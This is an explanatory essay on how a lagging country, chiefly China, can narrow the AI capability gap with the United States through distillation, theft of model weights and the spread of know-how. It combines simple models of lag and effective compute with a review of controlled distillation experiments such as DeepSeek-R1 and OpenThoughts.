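# How a lagging country can catch up in AI through distillation, theft and the spread of know-how

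## The leader, the follower and three channels between them

Technological catch-up in artificial intelligence (AI) happens when a country that is behind narrows the distance to the country in front. The leader is the country in front, or the companies that develop AI there, and the follower is the country behind. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between their best models, and the lag is that gap expressed in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China lags the United States by about six and a half months.

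A follower can close some of the gap through its own research, and it can also draw on the leader's work in three ways. Its developers can train a model on the answers of the leader's models, a technique called distillation. Someone working on its behalf can steal the leader's finished models or code. And its engineers can learn the leader's methods from papers, leaks and colleagues who change employers. Accounts differ on how much each channel has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*,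 from November 2026.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Building one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The work starts with pre-training. Developers feed an enormous quantity of text and other material through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The program predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

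A base model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example. When asked "What is the capital of France?", the pre-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3 may respond with "(2 points)", because the question looks like a line from an exam paper.

Developers deal with this in post-training, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. People can write the examples, but so can a more advanced model, and distillation depends on this. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a fixed check, such as whether code passes its tests,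 or from a second model that estimates which answers people would prefer.

CSET points out that supervised fine-tuning on human answers can only teach a model to match the people who wrote them. The same presumably holds when another model wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, and has produced programs that beat the world champion at Go. Developers also use it to make reasoning models, which write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A rival would want to train on these traces, but many providers hide or summarise them.

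Capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This shift probably helps a follower that copies, because post-training has usually needed much less computing than pre-training and can use answers from somebody else's model directly as training data.

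A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Developers of closed models keep the file private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). Customers send prompts and receive answers but never the weights, and the developer can monitor the traffic and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file, retrain the model for other purposes and run it where nobody monitors it. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can reveal part of how a developer made them. The training data and full recipe can still stay private.

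### What goes into capability

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND list three key inputs to modern AI: computing power (usually called "compute"), data and algorithms. People belong on the list too, since somebody has to combine the other three. "Algorithms" covers formulas in papers and also algorithmic know-how, which includes the methods, recipes and practical skill that make a model more capable or more efficient to train or run.

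One way to measure know-how is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so better methods had the same effect as roughly tripling compute each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that physical compute for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, which brings the growth in effective compute to around fifteenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could in principle match the leader's effective compute by using methods ten times as efficient, provided that the leader did not adopt them too.

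US export controls, which require a licence before advanced chips go to China, target compute because chips are physical goods that someone has to make, sell and ship. Data, methods and people are much harder to stop at a border, so distillation, theft and borrowed know-how all offer ways around the limit on compute. The US government said on 16 November 2026 that it would tighten that limit again.

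### Distillation, theft and the spread of know-how

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. The Straits Times describes a typical case, a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is attractive because the answer to an expensive query can be saved and reused. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. But the Shanghai team started with a large model that Alibaba had already pre-trained, and the 10,750 examples could not have replaced that pre-training.

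Distillation is legal in itself, and frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the terms or access limits set by the teacher model's owner. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic calls unauthorised distillation an attack. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accept distillation as a legitimate research technique in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), but describe the Chinese companies' use of it as malicious. Critics dispute this language. One reply,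 made throughout Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, is that the complaining companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

Of the three channels, theft of model weights would give the follower the most at once. An intruder, or an employee with the right access, would copy the file from the leader's systems, and the follower would load it onto its own chips. It would then have a working frontier model that it could adapt without further research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Intruders have breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance by getting into Microsoft's email systems. In 2024, RAND researchers devised a scale of five security levels for protecting weights, each matched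 to a stronger class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to know-how. Developers might not reach the top two levels for know-how without government help.

The spread of know-how is harder to picture, since often nothing identifiable changes hands. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several other developers built their own reasoning models, sometimes with several times less training compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, treats this as a case of innovations spilling over from one company to others. Just learning that an approach works can help rivals a lot, because they then know where to put their effort. Some methods are also very easy to pass on. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language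 models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A method helps the follower build its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of scoring answers by people's preferences, before its inventors published it. The adversary could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a model to deploy. Only someone with the chips, data and engineers to train models could use the method, although a thief without these resources could sell the secret.

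The gains also last for different lengths of time. A student model falls behind when a better teacher appears, and followers seem to know this. When Anthropic released a new model during a collection campaign that it attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. Stolen weights don't include the leader's later improvements. If the follower's own models are about six months behind, a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of them for about six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a range of weeks to years for know-how, depending on how soon somebody else finds the same method or a better one.

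The leader's companies can do more to stop distillation than theft or the spread of know-how, because the follower has to keep getting answers from their models. CISA, the NSA and the FBI asked developers to detect suspicious use better, to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers of API access, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

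| Channel | What moves | What the follower must still supply | How soon the gain goes stale | Lawful? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Selected skills, in the form of the teacher's answers and sometimes its reasoning traces | A base model, chips to train and run the student, engineers, access to the teacher | When the leader's next model appears, unless the follower collects again | Generally yes, but often a breach of the provider's terms; US officials say some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property | The teacher's owner, together with cloud platforms and API resellers |
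| Theft of weights or code | The finished model, or the software that builds and runs models | For weights, chips and engineers to run them; for code, a training run as well | Weights: roughly the length of the lag. Code: as long as the methods in it stay useful | No | The developer, with government help against the strongest attackers |
| Spread of know-how | Methods, recipes and skill | Chips, data, engineers and a training run of its own | Weeks to years | Yes for published work and ordinary hiring; no for trade secrets that someone takes along | The developer, while the method is secret; nobody after publication |

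### Catching up, overtaking and wide use

Copying brings the follower closer to the leader, but to get ahead it must add something of its own, such as more compute, better methods or further reinforcement learning on top of what it copied. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, and the Shanghai researchers cautioned that too much of it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A stolen model is only as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft. Epoch AI similarly argues that, of the ways a developer short of compute can make better use of what it has, only faster innovation offers a chance of overtaking, while copying methods and outputs mainly helps it keep up.

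Catching up also makes it easier to leap ahead later, because a follower that has caught up cheaply has chips and money left for original work and begins that work from a better position. Know-how blurs the distinction between catching up and leaping ahead the most, because the follower can combine a borrowed method with ideas that the leader does not have.

Even after a model is trained, serving it to millions of people also takes a lot of computing power, because every answer requires computation. In July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that quickly topped global leaderboards. Within days the company conceded on X that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* attributes such problems to the shortage of chips in China's data centres. Open release offered a partial solution, since companies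 elsewhere with better access to chips could run the model instead.

A country can also trail on tests and still supply the models that businesses choose. The most advanced product does not necessarily become the industry standard, and Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* illustrates this with a bank in Singapore. By 2025 the bank had built around 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which it could adapt freely and keep on its own computers.

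### Why copying is hard to tell from independent progress

Several explanations could account for how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, with apparently far less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit the performance of DeepSeek's models at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they count distillation from reasoning models. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns from at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from US models, and that it used the results to train R1 and its sister model V3. R1 also came out after o1 had shown that the approach worked. Almost any mixture of these explanations is compatible with a tenfold saving in compute.

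Examining a model may not reveal much about whether it was copied from a rival. Its weights do not include a list of the texts it was trained on, and most developers disclose little about their training data. Engineers who read the same papers and aim at the same tests are likely to build similar models without copying anyone. A model may also have learnt from a rival's answers by accident, because people post them online. The parties who know most about what happened also have a stake in how others interpret it. Anthropic supports chip export controls and argues that its findings strengthen the case for them, while Chinese officials have defended distillation as standard practice.

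It therefore makes sense to weigh each kind of evidence separately. Experiments with a known teacher and student can measure how much copying helps, but not what any company did in secret. A provider's logs may link millions of requests to a particular developer without showing how much they improved that developer's next model. Court cases and breach reports cover only the thefts that somebody noticed. Measurements of the gap between leader and follower capture the combined effect of every channel and the follower's own research, but don't separate them.

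## What theory predicts about catching up by copying

Simple models of AI progress can show how much a given amount of copying would help a follower and how long the benefit would last, though they can't show what any developer actually copied. The simplest model assumes that capability depends only on effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), so it treats copying as an increase in the follower's effective compute.

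### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose that the leader has G times as much effective compute as the follower, and that both multiply theirs by g every year. T years ago, the leader had its present effective compute divided by g^T. The follower today has the leader's present effective compute divided by G. The two are equal when g^T = G, and taking logarithms gives the lag:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

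The gap here is the ratio G. As long as both sides grow at the same rate, the lag stays constant.

If the leader's physical compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. These rates are close to the historical ones that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years, behind, which is about ten months. A follower with a hundredth is only about 20 months behind, because the leader takes about ten months to grow tenfold.

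Now suppose distillation triples the follower's effective compute. The gap falls from tenfold to 3.3-fold, and the lag falls to about five months. Tripling takes the same five months off the lag whether the original gap was tenfold or a hundredfold, as long as the follower keeps distilling from the leader's newest models.

The lag is also sensitive to growth rates. If the follower could add no more compute, and only its efficiency kept growing threefold a year, it would need ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, to reach the leader's present level. By then, a leader still growing fifteenfold a year would have nearly 300 times the follower's effective compute. If the follower's effective compute instead grew twelvefold a year, the lag would lengthen by only about one month each year.

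Stolen weights close the gap at once but don't improve afterwards. In the tenfold case, the lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month each month. After ten months the follower's own models, which have kept improving at the old rate, match the stolen model, and the follower is ten months behind again. Its lag averages about five months over that period, so one theft every ten months would reduce the lag roughly as much as distillation that permanently tripled the follower's effective compute.

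The theft would have a lasting effect if the stolen model sped up the follower's research. If the efficiency of the follower's methods then grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, its own models would reach the stolen model's level after about nine months. The follower would then be about nine months behind the leader, so this modest speed-up would leave a gain of about one month.

### Reaching a level and reaching the leader

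A follower that copies nothing will still reach today's frontier eventually, because any given capability gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe performance as a function of spending on training compute. Better chips give more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, which lets more developers reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect). This helps the biggest spenders too, so they reach new capabilities first while others are still reaching the old ones.

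In the tenfold case, the follower reaches the leader's present level in ten months through the access effect, but by then the leader has advanced another ten months through the performance effect. Whether this counts as catching up depends on what the capability is for. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably find flaws in software, it matters when the follower reaches that point, and copying gets it there sooner. In direct competition, relative position matters more. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a small speed advantage can be worth a lot.

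Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders can barely improve and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency. When they relax these assumptions, the leaders' advantage grows, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret.

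Diminishing returns could have a similar effect to a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues model a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is effective compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, and α, set at 0.155, determines how quickly returns diminish. The paper compares a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The difference in loss first widens and then shrinks, because each extra unit of compute reduces the bigger spender's loss by less, while better chips and algorithms help both. With the paper's inputs, the difference peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. With an older estimate of α, it peaks after about ten years.

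On the same curve, a follower that stays exactly tenfold behind always lags by ten months, but the difference in loss shrinks by about a third every year. So a shrinking gap in scores does not by itself show that the follower is gaining on the leader.

A small difference in loss also may not mean a small difference in what models can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask which measures of performance converge when two developers' effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, converges. A measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute, provided that its growth is reasonably regular. This condition is very demanding, because squaring the compute adds only about 0.7 to log log C. Most measures without a limit will therefore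 show a lasting gap.

Two measures of the same skill can differ in whether they have an upper limit. The share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, so a follower will eventually look as good as the leader on that measure, but there is no limit to the length of the longest task a model can manage. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, but stronger chess engines still beat weaker ones. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute can sustain a gap where unbounded performance matters, but only delay a rival where it does not.

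### Why copying slows down near the frontier

The lag formula treats copying as a fixed multiplier. In reality the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, the follower's speed is

a + δ × gap

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the remaining capability gap that it closes each month by absorbing the leader's knowledge.

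If a follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed and copying closes 13% of the gap each month, the gap settles at about six months of the leader's progress. At that size, copying supplies the other four-fifths of the leader's speed (0.8 / 0.13 ≈ 6). Copying is faster when there is more to copy, so a wider gap shrinks toward six months and a narrower one grows toward it. Doubling the copying rate would halve the gap to about three months, but no rate would bring it to zero. Gan shows that the follower can never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

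If the leader stopped, the follower would need more than six months to catch up, because copying would dwindle and leave only its own slow research. The time needed is ln(1 + u) / δ, where u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. In this example u is 4, so catching up takes about 12 months. The six-month lag therefore understates how long the leader could pause without being caught.

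In Gan's main calibration, which also lets AI speed up research, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. Gan derives this figure from two assumptions, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lag would make the share 94% and an eight-month lag 58%.

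Distillation may also run into a limit of its own. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that a student's quality rises with the number of tokens (fragments of text) it buys from the teacher, but with diminishing returns and towards a maximum below the teacher's quality:

quality = maximum − k / n^t

Here n is the number of tokens, k reflects how efficiently the student learns from them, and t lies between 0 and 1. If t were one half, the student would need four times as many tokens to halve its remaining shortfall. They explain the maximum by arguing that distillation cannot create information that the teacher lacks. That seems right for a student that learns only from one teacher, but a student that learned from several teachers with different strengths could in principle surpass each of them.

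### Which channels favour the follower

Copying does not help a follower catch up if the leader gains just as much from the same source. Epoch AI makes this the test for any way of saving compute, which must help developers short of compute more than those with plenty. The lag formula gives the same result, since multiplying both sides' effective compute by the same number leaves the lag unchanged.

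Know-how does poorly on this test because the leader's engineers can read the follower's papers and study its open-weight models, and researchers change jobs in both directions. Gan's model has no such return flow, so it probably overstates how useful copying is to the follower. Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a training run to use it, and Epoch AI suggests three months as a plausible length. At fifteenfold yearly growth, the leader's effective compute roughly doubles in that time. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them the experiments needed to find out what works.

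Distillation does more to help a lagging country catch up, because a weak model can learn much more from a stronger model's answers than a strong model can from a weaker one's. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how developers short of compute could keep up, though it doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold gap. The leader can also reduce the benefit by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to selected customers.

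Epoch AI does not apply the test to theft, but stolen weights would easily pass it, because the leader already has them and gains nothing when someone else acquires them.

The alternative to copying is to invent better methods faster than the leader. A shortage of compute may encourage this, since developers have to be frugal and a failed gamble wastes less compute on a small training run. But experiments also need compute, and richer developers can pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers salaries around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It thinks developers with more compute are more likely to innovate faster.

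Some innovations also work better at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of two kinds: transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave a roughly 350-fold reduction in compute. This is a long extrapolation, since none of the models had more than 29 million parameters (weights), and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's trend.

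If the pattern holds, a follower can copy a method perfectly and still gain less from it than the leader does. If a new method's saving grew with the fifth root of compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get 63% of the leader's saving. After both adopted the method, a tenfold gap in effective compute would become sixteenfold, and the lag would grow from ten months to twelve.

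However, innovations of this kind may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer short of compute would find them hard to discover. If the follower learned from the leader which ones work at scale, it would not need tests that it lacks the compute to run. Know-how may therefore be more valuable to the follower than the size of the eventual saving suggests.

### When AI speeds up AI research

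All these calculations change if AI models do a growing share of AI research. The leader has better models and more chips to run them on, so it could speed up its research more than the follower. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. There has since been some evidence of larger gains in coding, though coding is only part of research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

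Suppose that, in the tenfold case, AI raises the growth of the leader's efficiency from threefold to ninefold a year and does nothing for the follower. After one year the leader has 30 times the follower's effective compute, but the lag has grown only from ten months to just under eleven, because the leader now advances much further each month. After two years the gap is ninetyfold and the lag is about 14 months. So during an acceleration, the lag in months can look almost stable while the gap in effective compute grows quickly.

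Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive, for the same compute, as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to make this advance and covers the second half of it in about three months. Even a short lead in time could therefore mean a large gap in capability.

The follower would share in the acceleration to the extent that it could copy the models doing the research. This makes theft more valuable than in the basic calculation, although a follower with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model. There may also be a limit to how much the leader gains. Writing for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make only limited progress if nobody can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If adding researchers soon stopped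 helping, the leader's larger supply would matter less.

### What the models leave out

A single number for effective compute does not show differences between skills. Distillation can save far more compute on a narrow set of tasks than across all tasks, so a follower may be almost level with the leader in mathematics but many months behind in general knowledge.

One also cannot simply multiply the gains from different channels. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to language models, they measured a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. Gains from copying probably combine in a similar way, since a follower that has already learnt a method from one of the leader's former employees may gain less from distilling a model built with that method.

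The argument from diminishing returns also depends on how developers train their models. It makes most sense when models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can teach skills that were never in that text, and the argument's proponents say they are uncertain whether it still holds for models trained in these ways.

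Finally, the lag formula takes the leader's growth as given, but copying could reduce it. In the model of Sen and colleagues, a competitor with a cheaper distilled model takes customers from the company it copied. If that left the leader less money for research and chips, the lag could shrink because the leader slowed down, without any improvement in the follower's models.

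## Controlled experiments on what a student model gains from its teacher

Those calculations assumed that distillation triples a follower's effective compute. Researchers can measure the gain in controlled experiments, because they know which teacher they used, what text the student saw and how a similar model performs without the teacher. However, most of the students are small, and none of the experiments below distilled a rival's closed frontier model into a student of frontier size.

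### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Developers originally used distillation to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to reproduce both the correct answers and a large network's probabilities. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. It might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. Both labels are wrong, but the ratio of their probabilities contains information about which things look alike.

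Training would barely register such small numbers, so the researchers soften them with a temperature, T:

probability of label i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for label i. At the normal temperature of 1, scores of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At a temperature of 5 they become 52%, 29% and 19%. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces this loss:

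loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher, student) + w × H(correct label, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, where p is the target and q is the student's prediction. It falls as the student gives more probability to the outcomes that are most likely under the target. The second term uses a temperature of 1 and usually has a small weight, w. Softening shrinks the training signal from the first term by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

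On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 mistakes and a smaller student network, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a setting that made the answer "3" too unlikely, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about them from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

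### What a customer can collect through an API

A follower usually has to manage with less. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not expose the information this method needs. Customers get text. They can choose prompts that cover the skills they want, collect the teacher's answers, throw out the bad ones (for instance by running the code or checking the final number) and fine-tune a base model on the rest. The loss is then

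loss = −(1/N) × Σ_t log q(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, N is the number of tokens and q is the probability that the student gave to that token. Training makes the student more likely to write exactly what the teacher wrote. If two next words were almost equally likely, the text contains only one of them. Asking the same question several times recovers some of the missing variety.

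Reasoning traces make this text much more useful. The answer to a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number below 1,000, so a student trained only on answers would have at most three digits per problem to learn from. The worked mathematics solutions that DeepSeek used for distillation average about 6,100 tokens, and the student is trained to predict each one. The solutions include intermediate steps, checks and changes of approach.

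Traces also teach the student to write out its working, which gives it more computation to spend on each problem. DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, on competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8%, using 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers hardly raised its score, so the volume of text alone does not explain the gap.

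Training on reasoning traces may do more than make a model's answers longer. The developers of Olmo 3 trained even its non-reasoning version on reasoning traces first. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), this improved its mathematics and code without lengthening its answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judges that data without the traces would be very hard to train on, though he bases this on experience and cites no experiment.

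### Early imitations of ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Vicuna's makers, for example, said their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

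Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their source judged about 70% of the imitation's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitations did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and training on more conversations didn't help. The 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues think such drops came partly from a mismatch between chatty training data and the format of the tests.

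The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, while the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. Fluent, confident answers probably misled raters who did not check the facts.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same 13-billion-weight base model on them. Its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. A larger base model helped more than extra conversations did. The researchers concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities it already has. They acknowledged that their data collection methods were fairly simple.

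### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is much more favourable to distillation. The company fine-tuned open-weight models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 805,000 examples totalling about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest ChatGPT imitation used. More than three-quarters of the examples were worked solutions in mathematics, code, science and logic, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The students learned from text alone and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

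| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

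MATH-500 contains easier competition problems than AIME, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions. The 32-billion-weight student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA, although R1 has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. The smallest student reached only 36% and 47%. The students differ in starting model as well as size, because the two smallest began as versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

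To measure how much the students gained from R1, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled version on AIME, 7.1 lower on GPQA and 17 lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. At this size, a model learned more from R1's solutions than from its own trial and error. DeepSeek did only one such run and did not give both methods equal compute, so a better reinforcement learning recipe might narrow the gap.

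Reinforcement learning worked far better on DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model, raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any prior fine-tuning on example answers. A follower that can train a base model this large therefore needs a teacher less.

One objection is that the base model's training data might already have included reasoning traces from the web. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI announced o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. So models can develop reasoning without traces to copy, though this one scored far below the distilled 7-billion-weight model, which reached 55.5% but had a newer base.

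### Better questions and weaker teachers

The R1 experiment does not show which parts of the recipe matter. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* with more than 1,000 experiments. In a typical one, they changed a single step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them. They then averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

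The choice of questions mattered a great deal. The best source of coding questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst, and using the two best sources beat using 16 by about five points. Extra answers to the same questions were about as useful as new questions. With the number of examples fixed, 16 answers to each science question gave an average score of 36.2, while one answer to each of many more questions gave 35.0. This makes it easier to build a large dataset from a small stock of good questions.

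Checking the answers did not help. A student trained on mathematics solutions that a GPT model had judged correct averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for one trained on a random selection. Solutions with wrong answers may still contain useful steps. DeepSeek may therefore not have needed to keep only correct solutions.

The most surprising result was that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, which is the stronger model overall and beat QwQ by 23 points on one of the science tests. For mathematics questions, students of QwQ averaged 44.2, students of R1 41.6 and students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 30.6. QwQ also came first for code and science. Guha and colleagues do not establish why QwQ teaches better. It comes from the same family as the student, so its text may have been easier for the student to reproduce.

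Lambert reports that Olmo 3's developers, like the OpenThoughts team, found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest available teachers. Losing access to the leader's newest model may therefore do a follower little harm in areas where a good open-weight teacher exists, but it could do more in new areas, because no other model can supply the worked solutions. Lambert mentions CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US developers are far ahead, as a case where a first batch of answers from a frontier model would be useful.

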